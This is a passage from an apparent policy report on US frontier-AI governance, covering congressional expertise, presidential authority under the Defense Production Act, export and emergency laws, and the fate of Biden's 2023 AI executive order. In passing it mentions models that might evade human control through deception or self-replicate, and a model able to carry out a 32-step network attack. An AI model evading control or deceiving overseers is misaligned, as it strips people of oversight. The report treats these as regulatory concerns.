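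An early warning helps a legislature prepare even if the predicted date is wrong. Congress has had several such warnings, so a lack of them does not explain why it has been slow. More than three years passed between Altman's first testimony and the Hugging Face attack. At Sanders's public panel in April, the AI researcher David Krueger complained that three years of warnings had produced little government response, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026).

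The four experts on that panel, two from North American universities and two from China, agreed that warnings such as Hinton's were not exaggerated. Hinton has put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10% to 20%. Tegmark thought the risk of civilisational collapse was probably much higher than 20%. But Sanders chose the panel, and a sceptic of AI regulation could assemble four equally qualified people who disagreed. Members should give more weight to agreement between witnesses invited by opposing parties.

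Surveys avoid that kind of selection, and they show how unsettled the forecasts are. In late 2023, Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The combined forecast was a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047. When the question was about machines fully automating every occupation, which sounds like nearly the same event, the date for a 50% chance was 2116. Many of these researchers would probably give earlier dates now, but a committee still should not base a statute on any one forecast if rewording the question can move it by 69 years.

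Congress can choose duties that make sense under several forecasts. Incident reporting, for example, would be valuable if Hinton is right and would impose little burden if he is wrong. A permanent ban on superintelligence carries a much greater risk if he is wrong.

### How much risk to accept

Some of the disagreement is about values, and better forecasts would not settle it. Kennedy said after the briefing that even a 1% chance of AI becoming a superior independent species would be enough to take seriously. Another senator could accept the same estimate and still think faster medical research justified the risk. Experts can help estimate the probabilities, but they have no special authority on how much danger the public should accept.

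House Speaker Mike Johnson called Congress "obviously less qualified" to write AI rules than the people developing the technology, according to Common Dreams' *'We Cannot Wait for Disaster to Strike'*. He is right that developers have more technical knowledge, but they would profit from a new model, while other people would bear much of the harm if it went wrong. Voters can remove members of Congress who weigh these interests badly.

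The FRONTIER Act leaves part of the choice to its licensed verifiers, who would weigh a model's benefits against its catastrophic risk. Congress could instead set the tolerable level of risk in general terms and ask the verifiers only whether a model exceeded it.

### From 81 witnesses to a permitting law

Thorough hearings don't guarantee that a committee's proposals become law. The House Energy and Commerce Committee held 18 hearings with 81 witnesses on energy permits, according to its *Chairman Guthrie Delivers Opening Statement at Rules Committee Hearing on Permitting Reform*. It used the record to write the POWER Act, a set of changes to the Federal Power Act, the Clean Air Act and other laws. But the permitting law that Trump signed on 3 December came from the Senate.

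Brett Guthrie, chairman of the House Committee on Energy and Commerce, said that the Senate bill left out some of the committee's priorities. He welcomed its provisions on pipelines, environmental reviews and lawsuits, but objected to parts that gave the federal government a larger role in electricity transmission, including cost allocation and the taking of private land (see the committee's *Chairman Guthrie Delivers Floor Remarks on Bipartisan Permitting Reform*, 2026). He had tried to soften those parts and voted for a compromise.

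Guthrie did not credit any clause to a particular witness. His committee's work covered some of the same broad subjects as the law, but that does not prove the hearings were the source, since energy companies had complained about the same delays for years. The hearings probably helped convince members that permits took too long, but Senate negotiators decided how to address the delays.

An AI bill could go the same way. If Energy and Commerce holds a long series of hearings on the FRONTIER Act in 2027, it should involve Senate staff early, so that the senators who write the final text have seen the evidence.

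### The staff who turn advice into law

A witness may recommend independent audits in one sentence. Committee staff then have to decide who qualifies as an auditor, what records the auditor can see and what happens if the company refuses. Lawyers in each chamber's Office of the Legislative Counsel turn those decisions into statutory language.

Outsiders who want to influence a bill's wording talk to staff directly. In September, AI companies and advocacy groups were commenting on the unpublished text of the Thune–Klobuchar bill, according to Semafor. Comments on specific clauses are more useful to a drafter than most testimony, but these comments are private, so the public cannot tell which company asked for which change. Obernolte and Trahan handled this better in June, when they published their draft and invited comments from everyone.

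Several offices in Congress can help staff assess what they hear.

| Office | Work | Approximate size |
|---|---|---|
| Congressional Research Service (CRS) | Research and confidential advice for members and committees | 600 staff; $136 million in fiscal 2024 |
| Government Accountability Office (GAO) | Audits of federal programmes; technology assessments | 3,500 staff; $812 million in fiscal 2024 |
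| Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), closed in 1995 | Long studies of technology for committees | 140 permanent staff; $22 million a year |

CRS can explain a bill within days, but it does not recommend policies or test models. GAO has had a separate science and technology team since 2019, with more than 100 staff covering everything from medicine to nuclear waste. GAO has a legal right to most federal agency records, so in principle it could examine the CAISI test results that the administration no longer publishes and advise Congress on them. It has no general right to inspect a private developer's models.

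Fellowships bring more specialists into congressional offices, usually for a year or two. The American Association for the Advancement of Science has run one since 1973, and a newer programme, TechCongress, places people with technical backgrounds. Outside organisations usually pay the fellows, so an office gets an engineer at little cost. But the funders may have their own views on AI policy, and many fellows leave just as they have learned how Congress works.

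More than a dozen Democratic senators told NOTUS that they use AI chatbots, most often Anthropic's Claude, and some use them for research or to draft memos. This may save time, but a senator who asks Claude about a frontier AI bill is consulting the product of a company that the bill would regulate.

### Reviving the Office of Technology Assessment

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 to study new technologies. A board with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans supervised it, and committees could request studies. Its staff also helped committees find scientists and judge conflicting expert opinions. After Republicans won the House in 1994, they stopped funding OTA and cut House committee staff by about a third.

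Ban and colleagues compared the two House committees that had used the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) most with other House committees, before and after OTA closed in 1995. The two were the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee, which requested 55 reports between 1990 and 1995, while the Small Business Committee requested one. Researchers made up 7.3% of witnesses before 1995. After the closure, their share at the two committees fell by at least 24% relative to the others and stayed lower in the following years.

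This suggests that a committee needs some in-house expertise to make good use of outsiders. The comparison is limited because only two committees were in the affected group and all committees lost staff at the same time. A new chair with different interests could also have changed who testified. Still, the House sent the FRONTIER Act to the same two committees, so the result is relevant to AI.

Congress never repealed the 1972 law that created OTA, so it could revive the office just by funding it. The House included $6 million for this in a 2019 spending bill, but the money was dropped in negotiations with the Senate. An office with 30 specialists would cost about $10.5 million a year, based on the think tank IFP's estimate of $350,000 for each technical employee at CAISI.

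Opponents reasonably object that GAO already assesses technology and that a second office could duplicate its work. OTA's studies often took more than a year, which is too slow for models that change every few months. Some Republicans also came to see OTA as biased, partly because of its critical reports on missile defence, and a new office could lose its funding the same way. In 2019 a review by the National Academy of Public Administration recommended strengthening CRS and GAO instead.

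For frontier AI, expanding GAO's team is a better first step than reviving OTA, because the team already exists and could hire sooner than an office that has to start with a director and a board. Congress should ask it for short papers delivered within weeks, alongside its longer studies, and for help choosing and questioning witnesses. Reviving OTA would make more sense if GAO's auditors proved unwilling to give quick advice on uncertain evidence. Neither office could verify a developer's claims without access to the model, so a statute would also have to provide that access.

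### What the new caucus can add

The House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which started on 19 November, could help members get expert advice. It plans to have developers, independent experts and officials brief members and staff after a serious AI incident. It also wants to connect congressional offices with specialists and give members outside the responsible committees a way to contribute, according to the Office of Rep. George Whitesides' *Reps. Whitesides, Moran, and Beyer Launch First Congressional Caucus Focused on AI* (2026). Most members do not sit on Energy and Commerce or the Science Committee, but they will all have to vote on an AI bill.

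Seven of the AI safety caucus's 26 founding members are Republicans, as is its co-chair, Moran (Smalley, 2026, *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*). The founding members include Greg Casar, who wants to ban superintelligence, and both sponsors of the FRONTIER Act. They are unlikely to agree on one bill, but they could agree on what happened in an incident, which would be a useful start.

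The caucus will probably hear first from the company whose model caused the incident, and that company may not yet know much. The caucus should invite outside investigators as soon as they have seen the records, and publish a short account of each briefing without security details. A committee that later took sworn testimony could use these accounts to check whether the company had changed its story.

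## What a president may order without Congress

To bind frontier developers before Congress acts, a president needs authority from the Constitution or an existing statute. That authority is easy to find for testing by federal agencies or for the terms on which the government buys AI, but very hard to find for an order barring companies from releasing frontier models without a licence, which a court would probably strike down.

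### The steel seizure of 1952

The usual legal test comes from a Supreme Court case over President Truman's seizure of the steel mills. Truman seized them by executive order during the Korean War because a labour dispute threatened to stop production. The Court ruled against him by six votes to three on 2 June 1952, according to Annenberg Classroom's *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer (1952)*. The National Constitution Center's *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* explains that neither Congress nor the Constitution had given him the authority.

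Courts now rely mainly on the separate opinion that Justice Robert Jackson wrote in support of the result. Jackson, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Company v. Sawyer*, divided presidential actions into three categories:

1. Congress has authorised the action, expressly or by implication. The president's power is at its greatest, and anyone who challenges the action has a heavy burden of persuasion.
2. Congress has neither granted nor denied the power. The president can rely only on his own constitutional powers, although he and Congress may share authority in a "zone of twilight" where the result depends heavily on events.
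3. The action conflicts with what Congress wants. The president's power is at its weakest, and a court can uphold the action only if the Constitution puts the subject beyond Congress's control.

Truman's lawyers conceded that no statute authorised the seizure, which ruled out the first category. Jackson also ruled out the second, because Congress had already set out three ways of handling such situations and Truman had used none.

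### A licence to release a frontier model

Suppose a president ordered every developer to get a licence from the commerce secretary before releasing a model trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. If Congress had passed Schiff's MONITOR Act, which would require government approval for such releases, the order would belong in the first category. Without such a law, the government would have to find authority for the order in an older statute or defend it in the second category.

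Even if Congress had passed no law on the sale of AI software within the United States, the president would still need a power of his own to regulate it. Selling software to American customers is commerce, which the Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate. The president could cite his command of the armed forces and his role in foreign affairs, but neither obviously extends to a company in California selling a coding assistant to a bank in Ohio.

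A developer would argue that the order belongs in the third category. It could say that Congress chose a voluntary approach when it asked NIST for a voluntary framework on AI risks. That argument is rather weak, since the law is almost six years old and does not mention licences. Bills that died in committee are even weaker evidence of what Congress wanted. The second category therefore fits best, and the order would probably fail there anyway.

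### The statutes an order could use

Four existing statutes could support some orders on AI.

| Statute | What an order could require of a frontier developer | Example of use on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act | Fill government orders first; report on models and tests | Reporting duties in Biden's 2023 order |
| Export Control Reform Act | Get a licence before sending a model abroad | Controls on two Anthropic models in June 2026 |
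| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | End dealings with particular foreign customers or investors | Limits on American investment in Chinese AI, ordered in 2023 |
| Federal procurement law | Accept terms on testing or use when selling to the government | Trump's 2025 order on political neutrality in models that agencies buy |

*Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a 2024 legal memo from the Institute for Law & AI, lists the first three among the most promising options. It also concludes that a robust system for tracking and licensing frontier models would almost certainly need new legislation.

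### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act (DPA) in 1950, at the start of the Korean War. Title I lets the president put government orders ahead of a company's other work, make the company accept contracts, and allocate materials, services and facilities for national defence. Title III authorizes loans, purchases and subsidies for production. Title VII lets the government collect information from companies. The original act also let the government requisition property and set prices, but Congress allowed those powers to expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense.

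Biden used only the DPA's information power. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to go much further after Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. He gave the company three days to accept his terms or face an order under the DPA, probably under Title I, according to the law professor Alan Rozenshtein. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) shows that the legality of such an order depends on exactly what the government demands.

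The government could lawfully use the Defense Production Act to demand faster access to Claude as Anthropic already sells it. It is less clear whether the government could demand Claude without the contractual limits. The government would argue that this is the same product on different terms, while Anthropic would argue that it has never sold such a product. Rozenshtein thinks the act's broad wording on allocation arguably favours the government, though presidents have barely used the allocation power since the Korean War. An order to retrain Claude without its safeguards would be the hardest to defend, because the act does not clearly let the government order something a company doesn't make, and forced retraining might also violate the First Amendment.

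None of these demands resembles a licence, because Title I helps the government obtain products rather than keep them off the market. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) explains that, to control how companies distribute a material to civilians, the president must also find that it is scarce and essential to defence, and that the government could not otherwise get enough without seriously disrupting the civilian market. A finished model is hard to call scarce, since its developer can copy it almost for free. The government could answer that the chips needed to run it are scarce, but that would be an odd reason for stopping a release on safety grounds.

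The information power in Title VII is more useful, because a safety office needs to know what developers are building, but it includes no power to forbid a release. In *Kicking the Tires*, Ball and Frazier (2026) doubt that it could even force a company to hand over a model for vetting. They note that officials normally use it to inspect a company's books, records and property for weaknesses in defence supply chains.

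Most of the act is temporary, and its main powers were due to expire on 30 September. On 2 September Trump signed a stopgap law that extends various programmes until 11 December, according to the National Law Review's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA's TSCA Fee Authority* (2026). An August draft from the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) included an extension of the DPA. Trump used the act for oil production on 22 October (The Straits Times, *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining*), so his administration evidently considered it still in force. If the DPA was also extended until 11 December, a president could lose the power to demand reports from AI companies next week. The act previously lapsed in October and November 2025.

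A House bill would renew the DPA until 2031 but let the president use Title I only in a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. The Financial Services Committee approved it 41 to 0 in April. The new condition would be mild, since the president declares national emergencies himself.

### Export controls

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 comes closest to the hypothetical licence. It lets the Commerce Department require a licence before a company sends controlled software or technology abroad, or shares some kinds of controlled technology with a foreign national inside the United States. The department can control a new item without asking for public comment, and the act exempts its decisions from most ordinary judicial review. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have covered the weights of the most powerful closed models.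 The Trump administration abandoned it that May, before companies had to comply.

The act's weakness is that it covers exports, so a developer that sold a model only to Americans in the United States and kept the model's weights in the country would have little reason to apply for a licence. The rules also generally exclude published software, so they don't stop a company from releasing a model for anyone to download, which may be the hardest kind of release to reverse.

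### Emergency economic powers and the tariff ruling

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) also concerns foreign dealings. The president must first declare a national emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat that comes largely from abroad. He can then investigate, regulate, block or prohibit transactions in property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. Presidents have mostly used the act for sanctions. An order under the act could stop an AI developer from serving a particular Chinese company, but a sale between American companies usually involves no foreign interest. The government could argue that a developer's foreign shareholders create such an interest, but that reading would extend a statute about foreign threats to much of the American economy.

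In 2025 Trump used IEEPA to impose tariffs on imports from almost every country, including a total rate of 145% on most Chinese goods at one stage. The government relied on the words "regulate" and "importation" in the act. On 20 February 2026 the Supreme Court held 6–3 in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* that the act does not authorise tariffs. The majority reasoned that a tariff is a tax, that Congress grants the power to impose tariffs expressly and with limits, and that no president in almost 50 years had read IEEPA as granting that power.

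The six justices disagreed about the reasoning. Chief Justice John Roberts applied the major questions doctrine, under which the EPA had lost in 2022 because Congress had not clearly authorized its action. Only Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett joined him in this. Elena Kagan, Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson thought the ordinary reading of the statute was enough to decide the case.

The ruling makes it harder to read a general AI licensing requirement into broad words such as "allocate" or "regulate". Congress has expressly required licences for nuclear power plants and government approval for new drugs, so a court would expect an equally express requirement for frontier models. Declaring an emergency would not necessarily help the president, since Roberts rejected an exception for emergency statutes.

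But the ruling leaves the government's existing tools for foreign dealings in place. IEEPA expressly lets the president act through "instructions, licenses, or otherwise", so a licence for transactions with foreign customers has a much stronger legal basis than a tariff. The Court also declined to define the limits of the power to regulate imports. Only three justices joined the part on major questions, so the ruling did not settle whether that doctrine applies to national security outside tariffs. The three dissenters would exempt foreign affairs from the doctrine, and Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson have read broad delegations generously in earlier cases, as Gorsuch complained. A well-drafted AI order might win five votes among those six, so the government has some reason to issue one.

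### Procurement law and the vaccine mandate

The government can refuse to buy from a company that doesn't accept its terms. A 1949 procurement law lets the president set policies for an economical and efficient system of federal purchasing. In 1979 a federal appeals court let President Carter use the law to make contractors follow wage and price guidelines, because lower costs for contractors could save the government money.

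President Biden used the same law in September 2021 to make federal contractors require their workers to be vaccinated against COVID-19. His administration argued that vaccinated workers would miss less work. Three federal appeals courts, in rulings between August 2022 and January 2023, found that he had probably exceeded his authority. They accepted that the government may care about its suppliers' performance, but not that this let the president control the health decisions of millions of workers. A fourth court upheld the mandate in April 2023, but Biden revoked it the next month, and the court later withdrew its ruling because the dispute was over. The Supreme Court never ruled on the contractor mandate, and its 2022 decision against a vaccine rule for 84 million workers concerned workplace safety law.

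These cases leave room for AI rules that concern the product the government buys. If the Pentagon wants a model to help plan operations, requiring security tests of that model is clearly connected to the purchase. Requiring the supplier to get a licence for every other model it sells would look much more like the vaccine mandate. It also wouldn't bind a developer willing to give up federal contracts.

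### Money, penalties and lawsuits

No executive order can appropriate money. A president can tell CAISI to test more models, and may be able to lend it staff from other agencies, but only Congress can increase its budget.

An order cannot create a new crime or civil penalty either. The president has to use the penalties in the statute on which the order relies. If no statute with criminal penalties supports the order, prosecutors cannot charge anyone with violating it. The penalties vary widely. Wilfully refusing to provide information under the DPA carries a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine would be trivial for a large developer, but the prison term might matter more to its executives. Export violations can bring up to 20 years in prison.

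The president also can't give injured people a right to sue a developer for breaking an order. Congress has to create that right, and Trump's AI orders, like most executive orders, end by stating that they create no enforceable rights. An order can't override a state's AI law either, so Executive Order 14365 relies on lawsuits and threats to withhold funding.

### What an order can start at once

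A president can act quickly when he is instructing federal employees. He can tell agencies to test models, share intelligence about cyber threats and protect their own computers. He can also change what the government buys. In January Hegseth directed the Defense Department to put "any lawful use" language in all its AI contracts within 180 days. When Hegseth's deadline for Anthropic arrived in February, Trump told all federal agencies to stop using the company's tools, according to Business Today (2026). But the First Amendment can protect contractors from losing government business in retaliation for speech.

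Organising tests is less contentious when companies volunteer. In May Ball and Frazier proposed that developers let CAISI examine models with new capabilities two or three weeks before release. If the tests showed that a major cyber incident was imminent, the government could use an existing response fund to help companies and local governments look for weaknesses in their systems. They had in mind models such as Anthropic's Mythos. British testers found that Mythos could, with some reliability, carry out a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a person 20 hours. The proposal needs no new law, and Executive Order 14409 took a similar voluntary approach a month later.

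A president can also help competitors slow down together. Developers that agreed among themselves to delay a dangerous type of model might violate antitrust law, but under Title VII of the DPA, the government can sponsor voluntary agreements for national defence and give participants a legal defence against antitrust claims. This may be the president's most overlooked power for coordinating a slowdown, and it doesn't expire with the rest of the act.

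Companies may comply with a demand even if its legal basis is doubtful. Rozenshtein observes that Hegseth did not need to win in court as long as his threat was credible, and that other leading AI companies had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work. A developer could obey under protest and ask a judge to suspend the demand quickly, but one that also wants government contracts may prefer to negotiate.

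### The national-security argument

The case for broad presidential power is strongest when a single model poses an imminent threat. If intelligence agencies learned on a Monday that a model due for release on Tuesday could disable the military's communications, Congress could not pass a law in time. The president commands the armed forces, and the Supreme Court accepted in 1863 that he may resist an attack without waiting for Congress. In 1981 the Court also upheld a president's suspension of legal claims against Iran, even though no statute expressly authorised the suspension. It did so partly because Congress had passed related laws and had long accepted similar settlements. Government lawyers could argue that the DPA, export law and IEEPA are related laws of this kind.

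The president could arguably use export restrictions to control a model's domestic release, under a statute that already provides for licences and serious penalties. A company that offers a model online can't easily keep out every foreign user, so it may have to withdraw the model from everyone to comply.

Jackson answered much of the constitutional argument in 1952. Although American troops in Korea needed steel, he denied that a commander in chief was also commander of the country's "industries and its inhabitants". The Constitution gives Congress the power to raise and support armies, so the president does not control even military supply alone. Jackson would give the president wide latitude to use force against foreign enemies, but not to take over a business because of a lawful dispute at home. He also warned that emergency powers tend to produce emergencies, citing Germany's Weimar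 Constitution, under which governments suspended individual rights more than 250 times in 13 years.

The 1981 decision is also weak support for a general licence. In the tariff case, the Supreme Court stressed how narrow that decision was. A licensing system would cover harmless models as well as dangerous ones and would run for years, which gives Congress plenty of time to decide whether it wants one. The government has known about the risks of frontier AI since at least 2023, so it could hardly claim that it had no time to ask Congress.

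The reply to the export argument is that a president may not use a power over foreign sales to control domestic sales, which Congress left out of the statute. This is sound in principle but hard to enforce, because judges are reluctant to question a national-security reason and the export law leaves them little room to review one. A developer's best protection may be to verify reliably who its users are, so that it can keep serving Americans and make the government show that an export is taking place.

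A standing licensing requirement for all frontier models should therefore fail in court without a new statute. A temporary order to hold back one model, backed by specific evidence of an attack on government systems, has a much better chance, especially if it rests partly on export law. Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would put such emergency orders in Jackson's first category.

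## The 2023 executive order and its repeal

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed on 30 October 2023, was the first federal measure to require reports from frontier developers. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, the day he took office. Agencies had met many of the order's deadlines. The duties on developers ended with the order, but some of what agencies built under it survived, including the testing centre that became CAISI.

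### What developers had to report

The White House's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) used the government's power to collect information under the Defense Production Act (DPA). It gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from companies developing or intending to develop "dual-use foundation models." The order defined these as general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters that could pose a serious risk, for example by helping non-experts make biological weapons or by evading human control through deception. A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards to keep users away from its dangerous abilities.

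Companies had to report on three subjects:

- training runs, under way or planned, and how the company protected them against sophisticated attackers
- who owned and held a model's weights, and how the company kept them secure
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for flaws and dangerous abilities, and what the company did about them.

Until NIST published guidance on red-team tests, a company had to hand over results on certain dangers, such as biological weapons and self-replication, only if it had tested for them.

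At first the duty covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if they were trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA.

Owners of computing clusters capable of 10²⁰ operations a second had to report where the clusters were and how much computing power they had. At full speed, such a cluster would perform 10²⁶ operations in just under 12 days. Real training runs are slower, but the government would know from the reports, before any training began, who could build a covered model.

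### The survey and the unfinished rule

On 26 January 2024, two days before its deadline, Commerce sent a mandatory survey to the companies it had identified as developing or planning dual-use models. Under the FRONTIER Act, by comparison, large developers would have a year to publish a safety framework.

The order required continuing reports, which a single survey could not provide, so Commerce proposed a rule. The Federal Register (2024) published it on 11 September, more than ten months after Biden signed the order. Every quarter, a company would have to notify Commerce of any training run or cluster above the thresholds, including those it planned for the next six months. Commerce would then send detailed questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. A company that no longer had anything to report would have to confirm this for seven quarters in a row.

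The reporting burden would have been small. Commerce estimated that all the companies together would spend 5,000 hours a year on the reports. It thought that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds at the time, so 15 companies would average about 333 hours each. Commerce also noted that all or virtually all models then in use had needed less compute than the threshold, so the rule was mainly a way to learn about the next generation of models.

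The public comment period ended on 11 October 2024. Commerce had not finalized the rule when Biden left office, and it is unclear whether the department ever formally withdrew the proposal. It is also unclear how many companies answered the January survey. Such answers are generally confidential under the DPA, so outsiders cannot judge how much the government learned from them.

### Tasks for agencies, and who checked them

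Most of the order gave instructions to agencies. NIST had 270 days to write guidance on generative AI and red-team tests. The Energy Department had to develop tools for testing whether models could produce nuclear, chemical or biological threats. White House science officials had 180 days to write a framework for screening orders of synthetic DNA, and agencies that fund biology research then had to require funding recipients to buy from suppliers that followed it. That condition could influence private suppliers without a new law, because many of their customers depend on federal grants.

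The Commerce Department set up the AI Safety Institute at NIST in November 2023 to do much of the work on frontier models. In July 2024 the institute published draft guidance for developers on preventing misuse of their models. A month later, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let it test new models before and after release.

The White House regularly announced that agencies were on schedule. Axios' *Biden administration hits AI executive order deadlines* (2024) reported that they had met every deadline up to 26 July 2024. On the order's first anniversary, the White House reported that agencies had completed all the tasks, according to Andrews' *The White House AI executive order*.

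Two outside bodies checked parts of this record. Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) and its partners divided the order into 150 requirements and looked for public evidence that each had been implemented. Their *Tracking the U.S. AI Executive Order* counted a requirement as implemented only if there was evidence apart from the White House's own fact sheets. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) covered far fewer requirements, for which auditors examined agency documents and interviewed officials.

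| Who assessed completion | When | Tasks assessed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford HAI | After 90 days | 21 that the White House called complete | 11 confirmed |
| Stanford HAI | After 180 days | 69 that the White House called complete | 49 confirmed |
| GAO | June 2024 | 13 on management and hiring, due by March | 13 complete |
| White House | July 2024 | All due by 26 July | All complete |
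| White House | October 2024 | More than 100 | All complete |

The difference between Stanford's and the White House's counts does not prove that agencies missed deadlines. Of the 20 tasks that Stanford could not confirm after 180 days, 11 were in progress and nine lacked conclusive public evidence. Agencies may have withheld some evidence for security reasons. GAO's finding that agencies completed every task it reviewed probably makes compliance look better than it was, because the auditors chose tasks with clear results, such as convening a council of agencies' chief AI officers.

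Nobody outside the government appears to have checked the claim that agencies completed every task. Stanford HAI last updated the status of the tasks in June 2024. Completing a task could also have little practical effect. For example, the order directed Commerce to propose a rule requiring cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained certain large models, and Commerce completed that task by publishing a proposal that imposed no obligations.

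Even so, agencies carried out Biden's order better than earlier federal measures on AI. In 2022 Stanford researchers searched for evidence of how more than 200 agencies had carried out the main requirements of two orders from Trump's first term and the AI in Government Act of 2020. They found "weak and inconsistent implementation", according to Stanford HAI's *Tracking U.S. Executive Action on AI*. The inclusion of the 2020 Act shows that a statute did not guarantee compliance either. Congress held hearings after the findings came out, and the researchers later saw more agencies meeting their obligations (Stanford HAI, 2024).

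### How often agencies carry out orders

The political scientist Joshua Kennedy (2014) studied compliance over a longer period in *Executive orders are not always effective and presidential attempts to gain control*. He looked for final regulations that cited an executive order as part of their authority. In his data for 1989 to 2011, the chance that an order would lead to such a regulation was slightly under 2.5%. It rose to about 8.5% if the order named the agency, 35% if it asked for a formal rule, and more than 67% if it did both.

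The baseline is so low partly because many orders, such as those creating advisory committees, can be fully carried out without a regulation. *Implementing executive orders in the administrative state* (Kennedy and Rudalevige, 2025) still uses final rules as its measure because agencies' other work is hard to observe systematically.

Biden's order told Commerce to require reports from developers but did not tell it to issue a rule, and Commerce collected information through the survey without one. Kennedy's method would count this as no response, although the government had obtained some of what the president wanted. That count would be right about durability, however, because the survey created no lasting duty to report.

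Kennedy also found that agencies respond less often when their head disagrees with the president and when they have a larger share of political appointees. An agency's general political leaning makes no clear difference. Kennedy suggests that agencies with a larger share of appointees may be less competent, but he did not test this explanation.

Agencies also influence what the president signs. Andrew Rudalevige found that agencies outside the president's office write 44% to 49% of executive orders almost entirely by themselves, according to a Cato Institute review of his book *By Executive Order*. Presidents do better when they make it easier to win officials' support. An agency probably has fewer objections to an order it wrote, so a high rate of compliance does not always mean the president changed the agency's behaviour.

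### What ended in January 2025

Trump cancelled Biden's order through Executive Order 14148, which revoked dozens of his predecessor's directives. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, which made it federal policy to maintain and increase American dominance in AI. It directed officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy. It also called for an AI action plan, which the White House published in July 2025.

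The second order was necessary because revoking an instruction does not undo work an agency has already completed. Commerce had only proposed its reporting rule, however, so the Trump administration could ignore it. If Commerce had made the rule final in 2024, the administration would have had to remove it separately, probably after inviting public comment.

| Work under Biden's order | What happened to it |
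|---|---|
| Reports from frontier developers and cluster owners | The requirement ended |
| AI Safety Institute | Commerce renamed it CAISI in June 2025, and it continued to test models by agreement |
| Chief AI officers and public lists of agencies' AI uses | New guidance from the Office of Management and Budget kept them in April 2025 |
| NIST guidance for developers | It was always voluntary, so the repeal removed no duty |
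| Framework for screening synthetic DNA orders | Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it in May 2025 |

After the repeal, the Office of Management and Budget issued two memoranda meant to speed up the use and purchase of AI, according to GAO, but they kept some of the same officials and procedures. The lists of AI uses began under Trump's own 2020 order, so he had less reason to abolish them. FedScoop reports that GAO later counted 94 AI requirements for agencies. These came from laws, orders and guidance under several presidents, so cancelling one order left many of the others in place.

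The repeal ended the instruction to survey AI companies, but Commerce kept the power to do so because its authority under the Defense Production Act came from a separate 2012 order. As long as Congress keeps the act in force, a commerce secretary could send frontier developers another mandatory survey.

Developers continued some safety work voluntarily. OpenAI and Anthropic kept working with the renamed institute, and the leading companies still published safety reports on most of their new models, though not always promptly. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its first safety report on the model about three weeks later. OpenAI published no report when it released GPT-4.1 that April, saying that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model.

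Biden's order had never required companies to publish anything, so these lapses cannot easily be blamed on its repeal. Companies' reports to Commerce were confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether companies became less careful after January 2025. There was also little time to find out, because California's SB 53 made several of these practices compulsory for the largest developers less than a year later.

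### How long orders usually last

Presidents leave most of their predecessors' orders alone. *Executive action that lasts* (Lowande and Poznansky, 2024) covers nearly 6,500 orders issued between 1937 and January 2021. Presidents never revoked 74% of the non-ceremonial orders. The average chance of revocation in the next full presidential term was 11%. It was about 4.5 percentage points higher if the next president came from the other party, but adding that to the average still gives a chance below one in six.

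The study builds on Sharece Thrower's *To Revoke or Not Revoke* (2017), which examined orders revoked between 1937 and 2013 and found that an order's survival depended on both its own features and later political conditions. Thrower argued that orders signed under divided government should last longer because they tend to be more moderate. Lowande and Poznansky also found this pattern, with a difference of about three percentage points. Biden signed his AI order under divided government, with Republicans controlling the House, but it was still revoked.

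These averages are a poor guide to a controversial order because they include many routine orders that no later president had any reason to change. The 2024 Republican platform promised to repeal Biden's AI order, so the order's chance of surviving a Trump victory was far below average.

The number of revocations is also a poor measure of how long policies have a practical effect. In 1986 Ronald Reagan revoked more than 360 orders at once, most of which had long been obsolete. Other orders remain in force after a successor has changed them. *Between Two Fires*, a study of how presidents revise executive orders, found that presidents later revoked 31% of the orders issued between 1949 and 2013, amended 21% and superseded 9%. Presidents changed fewer orders when they faced an opposing Congress or high public disapproval. Trump had Republican majorities in both chambers in January 2025, so Congress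 was unlikely to oppose the repeal.

Presidents have also revoked orders less often when the results are hard to reverse, as with orders to sell property, move equipment or assign staff to a particular purpose. Lowande and Poznansky found that presidents revoked 21% of these orders, against 30% of the rest. In 2015 President Obama recalled certain military equipment from local police forces. Trump revoked that order in 2017, but this had no practical effect on the distribution of equipment. The military had already destroyed much of what Obama recalled, including old armoured vehicles that it blew up for target practice in Michigan.

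Biden's order fits this pattern fairly well. The reporting duty depended on Commerce continuing to ask for information, so Trump could end it by signing a new order. The institute had engineers, test methods and agreements with companies, all of which the new administration could use for its own purposes and would have wasted by closing it. In July 2024 Axios expected the order to be much harder for a future Trump administration to repeal if agencies had completed most of its tasks. The prediction was wrong about the order but partly right about the institute.

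### Do orders lead to laws?

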